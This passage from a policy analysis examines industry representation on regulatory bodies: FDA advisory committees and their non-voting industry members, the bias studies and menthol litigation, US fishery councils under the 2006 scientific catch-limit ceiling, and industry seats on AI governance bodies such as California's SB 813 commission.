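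Howell's reasoning relies heavily on the SEC's power to intervene. Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer who represents brokers in other cases, told Financial Planning that the SEC's review is "symbolic at best" because the agency works from a record that FINRA compiled. Kennedy's clients give him a stake in the question, but the Supreme Court acted on a similar concern in the dental case, where an unused power to review decisions was not enough to protect a board from competition law.

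If a higher court disagreed with Howell and decided that FINRA's governors were federal officers, firms could no longer elect governors and the board could no longer appoint its public governors. The SEC might have to choose them instead. If her ruling stands, firms can go on electing governors as long as the SEC has final authority over what those governors do. That safeguard creates a risk for customers, because a firm that FINRA wants to expel urgently can now stay in business while the SEC considers the case.

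## FDA advisory committees and industry nominees without a vote

Brokerage firms elect FINRA governors who vote on its rules. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new drugs, vaccines and medical devices can go on sale in the United States, lets companies choose members of its advisory committees but doesn't let those members vote on the advice. In the lift board example, non-voting nominees did better than any others, as long as firms shared as much knowledge without a vote as with one.

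Most of the voting members are doctors and scientists from outside the agency. They discuss a product in public and vote on the FDA's questions, such as whether a cancer drug has shown a meaningful benefit. The FDA doesn't have to follow their advice.

### How companies and consumer groups choose

When the FDA wants an industry representative on a committee, it publishes a notice asking which industry organisations want to help choose one. They have 30 days to reply. The FDA then sends each organisation that replied a list of all those that did, and tells them to consult each other and agree on one person within 60 days. If they can't agree, the FDA's commissioner chooses. LegalFix's *Nominations and selection of nonvoting members of standing technical advisory committees* covers the federal regulation that sets out these steps, 21 CFR 14.84.

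This nomination right is very strong because it works like a binding list with one name, which gives the proposers all the power in Barberà and Coelho's analysis. The commissioner can decide not to use the procedure, but once it starts, the organisations lose control only if they fail to agree. The regulation doesn't say how they should settle a disagreement, so small companies have no guaranteed say.

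Consumer groups have less control over their representative than companies have over theirs. Anyone may nominate a candidate, although the FDA encourages people to go through a consumer organisation. An FDA employee then picks three to five nominees for a ballot. Consumer organisations and the consumer or health branches of federal, state and local governments vote on them, and the candidate with the most votes gets the seat. The FDA can therefore keep an awkward consumer advocate off the ballot, but it has no similar way to exclude an executive the companies agree on.

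Some consumer representatives have the advantage of a vote. When the FDA (2024) invited consumer organisations to help fill vacancies, it sought both voting and non-voting members.

### What the industry representative may do

The industry often chooses a senior executive as its representative. One FDA roster for the cancer drugs committee lists Tara Frenkl, a senior vice president at Bayer. The FDA has described the job as giving the affected industry's perspective, in this case drug makers', rather than a particular company's.

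A representative like Frenkl can join the discussion but can vote only on procedural matters, such as approving the minutes or setting the date of the next meeting. According to LegalFix's *Rights and responsibilities of nonvoting members of advisory committees*, she must also meet an extra condition to see other companies' trade secrets or confidential commercial data. She may not give a presentation at the committee's hearings. According to FindLaw's *Rights and responsibilities of nonvoting members of advisory committees*, the commissioner can remove her if she engages in "unseemly advocacy" or tries to exert undue influence over the other members.

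It's hard to say where useful advice ends and unseemly advocacy begins. Frenkl is doing her job if she tells the committee that no factory could run the test it wants, but she may be breaking the rules if she says so every time a member raises a safety concern, even if everything she says is true.

The limits on persuasion matter at least as much as the missing vote. McKenzie reports in *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'* that in April 2026 the cancer drugs committee voted 6–3 against AstraZeneca's breast cancer drug camizestrant. If an industry representative had been able to vote in favour, the committee would still have opposed the drug, 6–4. Persuading two of the six opponents would have reversed the result.

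The regulations don't require non-voting members to have technical expertise, according to Chan Robles' *Members of Advisory Committees*. Companies can still send someone who has run clinical trials for thirty years, and they often have good reason to. But the lack of a requirement suggests that the FDA doesn't include these members mainly for their knowledge.

### Stricter rules for experts who vote

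Voting experts serve as individuals, even if an organisation nominated them. The federal law that normally keeps Reserve Bank directors out of matters affecting their own finances also applies to these experts. An expert who owns shares in a company whose drug is under review may not be able to take part unless the FDA grants a waiver.

The regulation exempts industry representatives from this law for financial interests they share with the industry they represent, on the grounds that they are there to represent those interests and have no vote. It describes the interests as "too remote and inconsequential" to affect their service. An executive whose whole career depends on the industry could therefore take part in a meeting that a professor with a modest shareholding in a drug company might have to miss.

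The exemption has some logic. Everyone at the meeting knows whom the executive represents and can discount what she says, while the professor's colleagues expect disinterested advice. But the exemption makes sense only if a representative's influence comes mainly from voting, because her financial interests also matter if she can persuade the other members.

FDA guidance that took effect in 2002 introduced new disclosure policies for meetings about specific products but not for meetings about general issues, according to Public Citizen's *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*. General issues can be worth more to the industry, because a committee that decides painkillers need less evidence could help every company that makes them.

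### Do financial ties change votes?

The main studies of bias on FDA committees cover voting experts, so they don't measure the influence of industry representatives. They are still useful because they test whether experts who receive money from a company are more likely to support its products.

Peter Lurie of Public Citizen, a campaign group that often criticises the FDA, published the best-known study with four colleagues in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2006. They examined 221 drug committee meetings between 2001 and 2004. Lenzer reports in *Conflicts of interest are common at FDA* that 73 per cent of the meetings included at least one member or voting consultant with a conflict of interest, and that 28 per cent of individual members and voting consultants had one.

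For meetings about specific products, the researchers found that people with conflicts were about 10 per cent more likely to favour the drug than people without them (relative risk 1.1). If 60 per cent of people without conflicts voted for a drug, for example, about 66 per cent of those with conflicts would do so. Managed Healthcare Executive (2006) quotes the researchers as saying, "Such a level of bias would never be tolerated in a jury."

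They also recounted the votes without the people who had conflicts of interest, which made the margins less favourable to the drugs but changed no majority. Supporters of the FDA saw this as proof that its conflict rules were working, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*.

On a committee of twelve with the average share of conflicts, three or four members would have a conflict. In the example above, their combined bias would add about a fifth of a vote. That would rarely change a majority, which makes the result less surprising. Lurie's team and the FDA's supporters could therefore both be right, since bias can exist without changing the outcome.

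However, the recount removed the votes of members with conflicts of interest but not their influence on other members. If a professor who consults for a company persuades two colleagues to support its drug, removing his vote leaves theirs in the total. The study therefore can't show that the committees would have given the same advice if those members had never attended. It may also have missed some conflicts, since people don't always report them.

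In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. According to the Milbank Quarterly (2016), the journal that published the study, she found a voting bias among experts with financial ties to only one company but, surprisingly, not among those with ties to several.

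One explanation is that an expert who advises six companies can risk displeasing one of them. Some of the companies may also be competitors, so a vote that pleases one may disappoint another. Or companies may want to hire the best specialists, who are less likely to let a single client influence them. If any of these explanations is right, counting an expert's ties is a poor way to measure bias, because the person with the most ties might be the least biased.

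Her results don't show that the money caused the votes. A doctor who has seen a drug work well might agree to advise its maker and later vote for it, and would have voted the same way without the fee. This explanation is most plausible for experts with a single tie, since they are the most likely to have taken on the role out of enthusiasm for a particular product.

Other studies give mixed results. In a study for the FDA, the research firm ERG examined conflicts and votes from 2001 to 2008 and found no statistically significant link between ties to a drug's maker and votes for approval. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* found a consistent but weak positive link when it used the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. With a broader definition, experts with conflicts were less likely to vote for approval. Level of expertise and other personal characteristics explained votes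 better than conflicts did.

Together, the studies suggest that any bias is small on average and may be concentrated among experts tied to only one company. They provide little evidence about a Bayer executive, who is tied to one company but mostly discusses other companies' drugs. She might want a competitor's drug to fail, or she might want the committee to be lenient with it so that Bayer's next drug gets the same treatment.

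Nobody seems to have published a study that isolates the industry representative's effect. Researchers could compare votes at meetings the representative attended with votes at meetings she missed, as long as she didn't choose which to miss. They could also check the transcripts for members who changed their position after she spoke. Until someone tries this, the idea that non-voting nominees add knowledge without adding bias remains a plausible assumption.

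### The tobacco companies' objection

The tobacco industry has argued that the FDA's Tobacco Products Scientific Advisory Committee was biased against it. The committee has twelve members, including three non-voting representatives of tobacco manufacturers and growers. Congress told it to report on menthol cigarettes, and in 2011 the committee concluded that taking them off the market would benefit public health.

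Lorillard and R.J. Reynolds, which sold menthol cigarettes, sued over three of the voting experts, who had worked as consultants and as paid witnesses against tobacco companies. In July 2014 a federal trial court agreed that the three had conflicts of interest. It ordered the FDA to appoint a new committee and not to use the menthol report, which the court called "at a minimum, suspect, and, at worst, untrustworthy" (Cormier and Clissold, 2016, *DC Circuit Vacates District Court Regarding TPSAC*).

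The D.C. Circuit threw out that decision in January 2016. The companies had claimed, among other things, that the appointments made harsh regulation more likely and gave the three experts access to confidential information, according to Justia's *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co. v. FDA* (2016). The court held that these harms were too uncertain to let the companies sue. The FDA had not adopted a final rule on menthol, as the D.C. Circuit's *Lorillard, Inc., et al v. U.S. Food and Drug Admin., et al* (2016) notes. Venable's *FDA Dodges a Bullet* (2016) explains that the FDA could use the report again and keep the committee as it was.

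The appeals court never decided whether the three experts should have been on the committee. The Washington Legal Foundation, which supported the companies, had warned that blocking such lawsuits would effectively stop courts from enforcing the laws meant to keep federal advice impartial. The warning is reasonable, and it applies beyond business. A patients' group that objected to an expert who had received money from drug companies would probably also find it hard to prove harm before the FDA made a decision.

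Public Citizen, which took the FDA's side, argued instead that the law on federal advisory committees doesn't allow courts to examine experts' scientific views to decide whether a committee is balanced. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity* distinguishes financial conflicts from "intellectual bias", meaning a member's strong prior convictions, but the two are hard to separate here. A doctor who testifies against tobacco companies may have both, and may have started testifying because of his convictions.

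If the FDA had to exclude every expert who had testified against an industry, that industry would have nearly a veto over its critics, even without a right to nominate members. But it would be inconsistent to worry about fees from drug companies and ignore fees from lawsuits against tobacco companies. The fairest approach would probably be to apply the same financial limits to both and not exclude experts for their scientific opinions.

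The case also suggests that the industry was not satisfied with seats that had no vote. It already had three people on the committee who could explain its position, and it still went to court over who could vote.

### The 2025 limit on company employees

In April 2025 the FDA's new commissioner, Marty Makary, announced that the agency would limit employees of the companies it regulates from serving as official members of its advisory committees, where the law allowed. He said their membership suggested "a cozy relationship that is concerning to many Americans". The FDA said that employees could still attend and speak at meetings, and that it would make rare exceptions when only an employee had the needed expertise. It also promised a larger role for patients and caregivers.

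The best argument for the policy is that people who see a drug company executive sitting with the committee may reasonably doubt that its advice is independent, even if the executive can't vote. If companies can still speak as visitors, removing their representatives might do little harm. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, said the arrangement looks "jarring" and found it understandable that people were asking questions.

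He nevertheless thought the change would achieve little. In BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won’t ‘Move the Needle Much’*, he says that industry representatives have no vote and little ability to sway the outcome, and that other members often value their perspective. He also says they have no financial interest in the outcome, but this is overstated because a company can gain or lose from a decision about a competitor's drug.

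Genevieve Kanter, who wrote the 2014 study as Pham-Kanter, generally supported Makary's interest in industry influence but thought the voting scientists' conflicts were more important. She said that an industry representative can, for example, tell the committee if its recommendation would cause manufacturing or supply problems. The company whose product is under review usually can't do this unless a member asks, and a speaker from the public part of the meeting can't respond later in the discussion. The committee could partly solve this problem by asking the company more questions.

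The law may limit how much Makary's policy can change. Kanter said people had interpreted a 1997 act as requiring an industry representative on every new committee, and guessed that the FDA might remove representatives from older committees. Under another interpretation, the requirement applies only to committees that consider clinical trials or drug approvals, regardless of when they were created.

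The cancer drugs and vaccines committees both existed by 1997, so their rosters are a partial check on her guess. In April 2026, about a year after the announcement, FDA's *Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee (ODAC) Roster* (2026) still provided for a non-voting industry representative and an alternate. In June, more than a year after the announcement, the roster for FDA's *193rd Meeting of the Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee* (2026) marked one person as an alternate industry representative. The cancer committee's consumer seat was vacant in both May 2025 and April 2026.

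A bigger change was that the FDA held far fewer meetings. Citeline's *US Advisory Committees* reports that meetings on drugs, biologics and related issues fell by more than half in 2025. No drug committee met between July 2025 and the end of April 2026. With so few meetings, it is almost impossible to tell whether limiting industry members improved the committees' advice. The drop also reduced the influence of independent experts and consumer representatives, who can't advise the FDA in public without a meeting.

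Makary resigned in May 2026, and his temporary successor, Kyle Diamantas, wanted more meetings. By then some committees were short of members; the one for cell and gene therapies had only four standing members in July, according to BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms*. On 30 September the FDA (2026) began a national search for voting experts and consumer representatives. Neither of the two notices described in Akin's *FDA Seeks To Recruit Scientific Expertise And Consumer Voices To Advisory Committees* (2026) included a call for industry representatives. Diamantas has since resigned, effective 4 December, and Sara Brenner is to replace him as acting commissioner, according to Bascom and Cooper's *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (2026).

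Giving patients and consumers a larger role may not reduce industry influence as much as Makary hoped. Kanter and her colleagues studied nearly 240 meetings of twelve FDA committees between 2013 and 2022. At about 38 per cent of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group with drug company funding, according to HealthDay's *Patient Reps on FDA Committees Often Have Pharma Ties* (2026). At 11 per cent, the group received money from the company whose drug was under review.

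A consumer representative with links to an industry-funded group attended 89 per cent of meetings of the committee for nervous system drugs. Representatives often didn't disclose such ties, according to HealthDay's *FDA Patient, Consumer Reps Often Tied To Pharma-Funded Groups* (2026). Industry funding is a serious problem for Ayres and Braithwaite's idea of using public interest groups to make capture more expensive, because a company that already funds a group may not have to spend more to win it over.

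The study didn't measure how these representatives voted, and a patients' group that takes a company's money may still criticise its drug. But other members know to discount what a Bayer executive says about drug makers, and they can't do the same for a consumer representative if they don't know who funds her group.

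## US fishery councils and catch limits set by scientists

People from the fishing industry hold most of the appointed seats on the councils that manage fishing in US federal waters. Unlike industry representatives on FDA committees, who can only advise, they vote on how many fish their industry may catch. In 2006 Congress let them keep those seats but limited what they could vote for, so the councils are a useful test of whether a body's powers matter more than who its members are.

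The Magnuson-Stevens Act of 1976 created eight regional councils. Each writes the plans for its region's fisheries, including how much fishers may catch and how they divide it. NOAA Fisheries, an agency of the Department of Commerce, approves or rejects the plans. Congress mainly wanted to push out foreign fleets and gave the councils little thought. Eagle, Newkirk and Thompson found only a handful of references to the council system in 1,200 pages of legislative history (*Taking Stock of the Regional Fishery Management Councils*, 2003).

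### How a fisher gets a seat

When a state's seat becomes vacant, its governor sends the Secretary of Commerce at least three names. The U.S. Code requires the governor to first consult commercial and recreational fishing interests about them, as far as practicable. The Secretary can choose only from the governors' lists, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Designation of Fishery Management Council Members*.

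This is a binding list, although the governor, not the industry, has the right to nominate. Fishing groups can lobby the governor about whom to nominate and then the Secretary about whom to pick from the list. In July 2025 the Center for Sportfishing Policy (2025), which lobbies for anglers, thanked the Trump administration for considering their "preferred candidates" and named eight appointees it considered friendly to recreational fishing.

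Each state has at least one seat of its own, which the Secretary fills from that governor's list. The Secretary fills the remaining "at-large" seats from the names sent by all the region's governors. At-large seats give the Secretary more freedom because a longer list is harder for any one governor to control.

The Act also requires the Secretary to seek a "fair and balanced apportionment" of seats, but only between commercial and recreational fishing. It does not require anyone to represent conservation or the general public. One Angler's Voyage (2026), a fishing blog, argues that few councils achieve even this balance. NOAA Fisheries' *2023 Report to Congress on the Regional Fishery Management Councils* (2024) lists the appointed seats in 2023 as follows.

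| Council | Commercial | Recreational | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| New England | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Mid-Atlantic | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| South Atlantic | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Caribbean | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Gulf of Mexico | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Pacific | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| North Pacific | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Western Pacific | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| All councils | 28 | 28 | 16 |

The "other" members include scientists, lawyers and a tribal representative. NOAA Fisheries concedes that the governors' nominations limit the Secretary's choices. It encouraged governors in the Gulf region to nominate more people from commercial fishing and governors in the South Atlantic to nominate people from outside fishing, but it could not require them to do so.

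State fisheries officials and one NOAA Fisheries official also vote on each council. Even with those officials' votes included in the total, fishing representatives held at least half of the votes on four of the eight councils in 2002. On the other four, they needed one or two officials to vote with them, which may not have been difficult to arrange. A member of the New England council told Eagle and colleagues that state directors "essentially represent fishing industry participants".

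### Voting on one's own fishery

Appointed members must disclose their financial interests in fishing, and those of their spouses, minor children and business partners. They can usually still vote on decisions that affect those interests. A member must abstain only if the decision is closely linked to an interest of more than 10 per cent in the fishery, or in the part of it under discussion. The 10 per cent can be a share of the harvest, the processing or marketing, or the vessels using the same gear.

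Suppose a council member lands 9 per cent of a scallop catch worth $100 million a year. Raising the quota by a tenth would bring her about an extra $900,000 a year if prices held, and she could vote for it. If she landed 11 per cent, she couldn't vote, but she could still argue for the increase and state for the record how she would have voted.

Council members rarely have to abstain. Eagle and colleagues found that more than 60 per cent of appointed members had a direct financial interest in fisheries their council managed, yet the agency could document only two recusals between 1997 and their study. In 2023 the official report recorded one recusal, by John Gourley of the Western Pacific council, who sat out a vote on catch limits for bottomfish because his company had a federal contract to collect data on the fish. Government lawyers based that decision on the general conflict-of-interest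 law, which also covers Reserve Bank directors, rather than on the 10 per cent test.

Council members defended these rules to Eagle and colleagues, saying that fishers were on the councils to represent their part of the industry and that the member with the most at stake often knew the most about a fishery. Because each council has only a few commercial seats, recusals might also leave commercial fishers without a voice. But about a third of the members who answered the survey recalled at least one occasion when they thought it was unfair for a colleague with a financial interest to take part. Fishers' knowledge is also a weaker reason to let them vote than it seems, because they can explain how a net works without voting.

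### Did fishing seats cause overfishing?

Overfishing means catching fish faster than the rate that would give the largest long-term catch. A stock is a population of fish that managers treat as a unit. It is "overfished" if its numbers have already fallen too low. In 2002, 66 of the 274 stocks with enough data were subject to overfishing, and 86 of 237 were overfished.

Eagle and colleagues thought the councils' membership and structure were partly to blame. They surveyed four councils, read members' financial disclosures and counted how often the federal agency rejected the councils' decisions. More than half of the voting members replied, but only 24 per cent of those on the Gulf council did. The Pew Charitable Trusts, which campaigns for ocean conservation, initiated and sponsored the study.

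They found that 83 per cent of appointed members represented fishing interests in 2002. *Membership of the eight Regional Fishery Management Councils in the United States* (Okey, 2003) reported similar figures for 1990 to 2001. Commercial fishing representatives made up 49 per cent of appointed members, recreational fishing representatives 33 per cent and everyone else 17 per cent. Okey called the process "industry-captured" and proposed an experiment in which the law would fix the division of seats to favour the general public.

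The Gulf council's management of king mackerel shows how the seats could lead to overfishing. In 1992 the stock was already overfished, and the council's own mackerel committee recommended a quota of 6.1 million pounds, the most that scientists thought safe. Anglers traditionally got 68 per cent of the quota, which would have allowed each of them 1.5 fish a trip, down from three. The limit had to be a whole number, and many council members didn't want to cut it to one. The council therefore allowed two, and raised the total quota to 7.8 million pounds so that commercial boats would keep their share. Fishers then caught 9.8 million pounds.

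The federal official on the council voted against the quota because he thought it broke the law, but the agency's regional administrator later approved it. The agency had the power of review that the Supreme Court later required for dental boards, but rarely used it. Eagle and colleagues estimated that the agency rejected about one in 250 of the councils' individual measures between 1980 and 2000.

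The mackerel case looks like corrosive capture, although overfishing eventually hurts fishers too. Eagle and colleagues explain this with research on how people manage shared resources. A lower quota hurts a fisher immediately, while the stock's recovery is distant and uncertain, and he may hope the scientists are wrong.

Comparing councils gives less support to the idea that their membership caused overfishing. On the South Atlantic council, six of the seven appointed members came from fishing in 2002, and half of its major stocks with known status were subject to overfishing. On the North Pacific council, which manages the waters off Alaska, five of seven came from fishing, and none of its major stocks with known status were subject to overfishing. One seat is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

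The North Pacific council almost never set a limit above the scientists' advice. It also capped the total catch of bottom-dwelling fish in the Bering Sea at 2 million tonnes, even when scientists thought a larger catch would be safe, and made the industry pay for independent observers on boats longer than 60 feet. Eagle and colleagues suggest that the council began these practices in its early years, when foreign fleets caught most of the fish. Strict limits did Americans little harm then, and American fleets wanted plenty of fish left for when they had enough boats to catch them. Critics replied that some of Alaska's crab stocks had declined under the council.

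### What Congress changed in 2006

Rather than try Okey's experiment, Congress made every council do what the North Pacific council was already doing. E Magazine's *Regional Councils* describes an earlier bill by Representative Nick Rahall modeled on the North Pacific's practice, and the 2006 amendment to the Magnuson-Stevens Act adopted the same basic rule. A council must set an annual catch limit for each fishery it manages, and the limit may not exceed the level its scientific committee recommends. The limits took effect in 2010 for stocks subject to overfishing and in 2011 for most others.

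If scientists estimate that overfishing of a stock begins at 10 million pounds a year, the committee might recommend a limit of 8.5 million to allow for errors in that estimate. The council could then set the limit at 8.5 million or lower, but not higher. Under this rule, the Gulf council's 1992 mackerel quota would have been illegal. Fishers can still exceed a quota, as they did that year by 2 million pounds, so the amendment also required measures to hold them to it.

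The councils have some influence over the ceiling, because each one appoints its own scientific committee and decides how much risk of overfishing to accept. Federal guidelines cap that risk at 50 percent. The committee's members are government scientists, academics and independent experts. They disclose their finances, but the Act's voting restrictions don't apply to them. In 2023, members of the Pacific council's committee recused themselves 13 times, always because they had worked on the analysis under review or supervised someone who had.

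### Did the ceiling work?

Overfishing has fallen a great deal since 2002, though the councils' membership has changed very little. The recent stock figures come from NOAA Fisheries' *Status of Stocks 2024*.

| | 2002 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks subject to overfishing | 66 of 274 (24%) | 23 of 372 (6%) |
| Overfished stocks | 86 of 237 (36%) | 42 of 263 (16%) |
| Appointed members from fishing | 83% | 78% (2023) |

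Part of the fall in the percentages could come from assessing more stocks, if the new ones were mostly healthy. But even if all 23 stocks subject to overfishing in 2024 had been among the original 274, the share of those 274 subject to overfishing would have dropped from 24 to 8 per cent. Most of the improvement seems to have come before 2022. At the end of that year, 24 stocks were subject to overfishing, according to the Global Seafood Alliance's *Report highlights successful fisheries management in U.S. waters*, and the number has stayed close to that since.

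The fall could have causes other than the ceiling. The first limits took effect in 2010, so they can't explain any fall between the 2002 count and that year, except where councils acted early because they knew the limits were coming.

Rebuilding deadlines may also have helped. In 1996 Congress required councils to produce a plan within a year of learning that a stock was overfished, and the plan normally had to rebuild the stock within ten years. Many of the early plans would have reached their deadlines at about the time the ceiling took effect. But in 2003 more than 60 per cent of the stocks under rebuilding plans were still subject to overfishing, so the deadlines had not achieved much on their own by then.

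Several councils introduced "catch shares" at about the same time. These give a boat or group of boats a fixed share of the total catch, so captains don't have to race each other for fish, and they can gain if the stock grows. Most of New England's cod fleet began using them in 2010, and the Pacific coast's trawlers followed in 2011. Anglers generally have no such shares, and in some fisheries they routinely exceed their catch limit, according to *Drifting Off Course* (2026), a report by the campaign group Ocean Conservancy. This suggests that catch limits work less well when managers can't control how many people fish.

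Fishers may simply have been fishing less. American landings fell from about 9 billion pounds a year in the early 2000s to 8.4 billion in 2023, which is too small a drop to explain much. But Alaskan pollock makes up much of that weight, so fishing for cod or snapper could have declined steeply without changing the total much.

The North Pacific can't help separate these causes, because it had no known overfishing of major stocks to reduce. A better test would compare stocks where councils used to set limits above the scientific advice with stocks where they had always followed it. If overfishing fell much faster in the first group after 2010, the ceiling would be the most likely reason.

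The ceiling probably contributed to the decline in overfishing, because it bans the kind of vote that raised the mackerel quota, but how much it contributed is uncertain. The number of stocks subject to overfishing fell by about two thirds while the fishing industry kept nearly the same share of the appointed seats, so the improvement did not require taking those seats away.

Council seats still matter for decisions that the scientists' catch limit doesn't cover. A council can divide a safe catch unfairly, which helps explain why anglers' groups care so much about appointments. Councils also decide how to limit bycatch, the fish and other animals that boats catch by accident. They have to reduce it only as far as is "practicable", which Ocean Conservancy says often means doing very little.

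### The case for keeping fishers on the councils

A hearing memo from the House Natural Resources Committee (2025) called American fisheries management the world's "gold standard". The industry's supporters argue that fishers deserve part of the credit, because they know which rules will work at sea and are more likely to obey rules they helped write.

Fishers have useful knowledge. Even Ocean Conservancy values what they notice on the water and wants their help testing new gear. But a country can use this knowledge without giving fishers a vote. Iceland and Norway consult their fishers and leave the decisions to government agencies.

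It is harder to tell whether votes improve compliance. In 2024 about 91 per cent of stocks stayed within their catch limits, which fits the claim but also the simpler explanation that managers monitor catches and tighten the rules after an overrun. The North Pacific council is better evidence for the industry's case, since its members accepted strict limits and paid observers long before the law required every council to follow scientific advice.

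### Cuts to the science since 2025

Congress has not comprehensively rewritten the councils' powers since 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Regional Fishery Management Councils* (2026), and the scientists' ceiling on catch limits is still law. In 2025 President Trump ordered NOAA Fisheries to promote larger seafood harvests, but an executive order can't override the statute.

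A bigger risk to the ceiling is that scientists will know less about how many fish there are. Since early 2025 NOAA Fisheries has lost nearly 550 of its roughly 3,000 employees, including many career scientists. In May 2025 the Council Coordination Committee (2025), which represents the eight councils, said cuts had left the agency less able to survey fish and assess stocks, and that the assessment schedule had changed in New England and the Mid-Atlantic.

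The number of assessments has stayed steady so far, with 180 in the 2024 financial year and 183 in 2025, but those figures don't show how recent the underlying surveys were. Even a cautious council can fail to protect a stock if its data are old. In the Gulf of Alaska, which the North Pacific council manages, survey ships went out only every other year, and scientists were slow to notice that Pacific cod were declining. The stock collapsed and the fishery closed.

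## Industry seats on the AI bodies governments have set up or proposed

Governments have given AI companies seats on several new bodies, but a public official or institution, not the companies, picks the members. Unlike appointments to the fishery councils, these are not restricted to a governor's list.

| Body | Who chooses the members | Place for AI companies | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's proposed commission (July 2026 draft) | Mostly the governor | Two of seven seats | Set voluntary standards for AI audits |
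| Working groups under California's signed act | A state agency convenes them | Engineers from competing companies | Advise the agency |
| EU Scientific Panel | European Commission | None for providers of AI | Advise, and raise alerts about risky models |
| EU Advisory Forum | European Commission | Balanced against non-commercial interests | Advise |
| US Homeland Security AI board (2024–25) | Secretary of Homeland Security | No fixed share | Advise |
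| US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology | President | No fixed share | Advise |

### California's seven seats

California came closest to giving AI companies a vote on official safety standards, through a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney. The bill, SB 813, was meant to have outside auditors assess AI systems, and it changed substantially before it became law.

The 2025 version had no commission. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813*, the state's attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI products, after assessing each organisation's plans, staff and independence from the AI industry. A certificate would have shielded a company from most lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Fathom, the outside group that sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

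TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, worried that the certifiers would get too little input from industry, according to a committee analysis in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). It wanted California to rely on established standards organisations instead.

In January 2026 McNerney replaced the attorney general's role in the bill with a California AI Standards and Safety Commission, which would have designated the auditors. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes this version, which the Senate passed by 31 votes to 7. By June the bill gave a state agency the power to designate auditors, and the commission would write the rules for them. It would write one set of standards for judging whether an AI system met Californian law, and a more demanding set for judging whether it went well beyond the law. It would also write the procedures for suspending bad auditors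 and the criteria for becoming an independent verification organisation (IVO), an auditor qualified to apply the more demanding standards.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes who would have sat on the commission and what changes McNerney accepted in July.

| Member | Who fills the seat in the June draft | Who fills it in the July draft |
|---|---|---|
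| From a business with more than 100 workers that develops or deploys AI | Governor | Governor |
| From a business with fewer than 100 workers that develops or deploys AI | Governor | Governor |
| Academic with experience of AI safety research | Governor | Governor |
| Representative of civil society | Governor | Speaker of the Assembly |
| Representative of workers' interests | Governor | Senate Rules Committee |
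| Accountancy member | President of the state Board of Accountancy, or a delegate | Governor, who picks a licensed accountant |
| Attorney general, or a delegate | Automatic | Automatic |

Encode, an AI advocacy group, objected that the June draft gave one branch of government too much influence, and asked for the legislature to appoint "a meaningful share" of the members. The July amendments gave the legislature two seats but also gave the governor the accountancy seat, so the governor went from five appointments to four, which was still a majority.

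The two seats were reserved for business, but companies had no right to nominate anyone for them. The governor could have chosen someone from any company that used AI, such as a hospital chain that uses it to read scans. A governor who wanted strict standards could have picked the head of a small firm that builds safety tools. If the commission had favoured big developers, the governor's office would have been the first place to look for an explanation.

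The 100-worker threshold was presumably meant to stop large companies from taking both seats. But headcount is a poor measure of an AI company's power, because a laboratory with billions of dollars can employ fewer than 100 people.

Replacing the accountancy member mattered because the Board of Accountancy regulates accountants, whereas the new member had to represent "the accounting and auditing profession" and have experience of checking AI and other technology. The commission was going to set standards for that kind of work. The change gave a seat to the profession that hoped to sell AI audits, alongside the two seats held by companies whose AI might be audited.

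An accountant wouldn't necessarily have sided with the AI companies, since stricter standards mean more work for auditors. The greater risk, of the kind Stigler described, was that the accountant could have supported standards that only accounting firms could meet, which would have kept out specialist groups that know more about AI.

Business members would have held two of the seven seats, the same share as in the lift board example, where two voting nominees did more good than harm. The commission would have been less safe if the accountant had sided with them, because the three would have needed only one more vote for a majority. The draft also set no quorum, so it lacked the protection Allensworth proposed for licensing boards.

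The seats might never have existed even if this version had passed. If another bill had also become law, the e-Safety Advisory Commission it created would have taken over the work.

### The Chamber of Commerce's objection

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless McNerney amended it, but its main complaint was about the body's limited expertise rather than a shortage of business seats. It argued that no seven people could know enough to write standards for healthcare, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. Established standards organisations bring together thousands of specialists and take years to write standards.

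This is a good objection, and it also weakens the case for the two business seats. An engineer from a chatbot company may know no more about hospital software than the academic or the attorney general does. If the commission had needed specialists in every field, it would have had to find them outside its membership. The committee's staff recognised this and suggested either giving the commission more staff or having working groups draft each standard and recommend it to the commission.

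The Chamber also asked whether the commission would have to follow California's normal rulemaking procedure, which includes public notice, a chance to comment and court review. The draft left this unclear. The standards were formally voluntary, but an audit that followed them would have counted as relevant evidence in a lawsuit, so companies would have had good reason to care about them. The committee's staff suggested that McNerney might require the commission to adopt standards through the normal procedure, which would have let outsiders challenge a standard that favoured the commission's members.

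### What California enacted

On 24 August McNerney removed the commission and the state's two sets of standards from the bill. BSA, a software trade group whose members include OpenAI, welcomed both changes. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that the Assembly passed the bill 67 to 6 and that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September.

Some accounts, such as the summary in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), still describe the old version, in which a commission oversees AI development. The signed act, Chapter 179, contains no commission and gives the work to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency.

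By January 2028 the agency must decide what auditors have to show to become IVOs and when to suspend them. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and "engineers from AI companies that are competitors". The groups advise the agency, which reports their findings to the legislature.

Requiring engineers from competing companies is a sensible precaution, because an engineer whose company already runs a test can correct one who claims it is impossible. The requirement helps less when all the companies want the same thing, such as a cheaper audit. The act also sets no balance between engineers and safety experts, so a group could have ten engineers and one safety expert. The engineers can't outvote the agency, but like the FDA's non-voting industry representatives, they can still persuade it.

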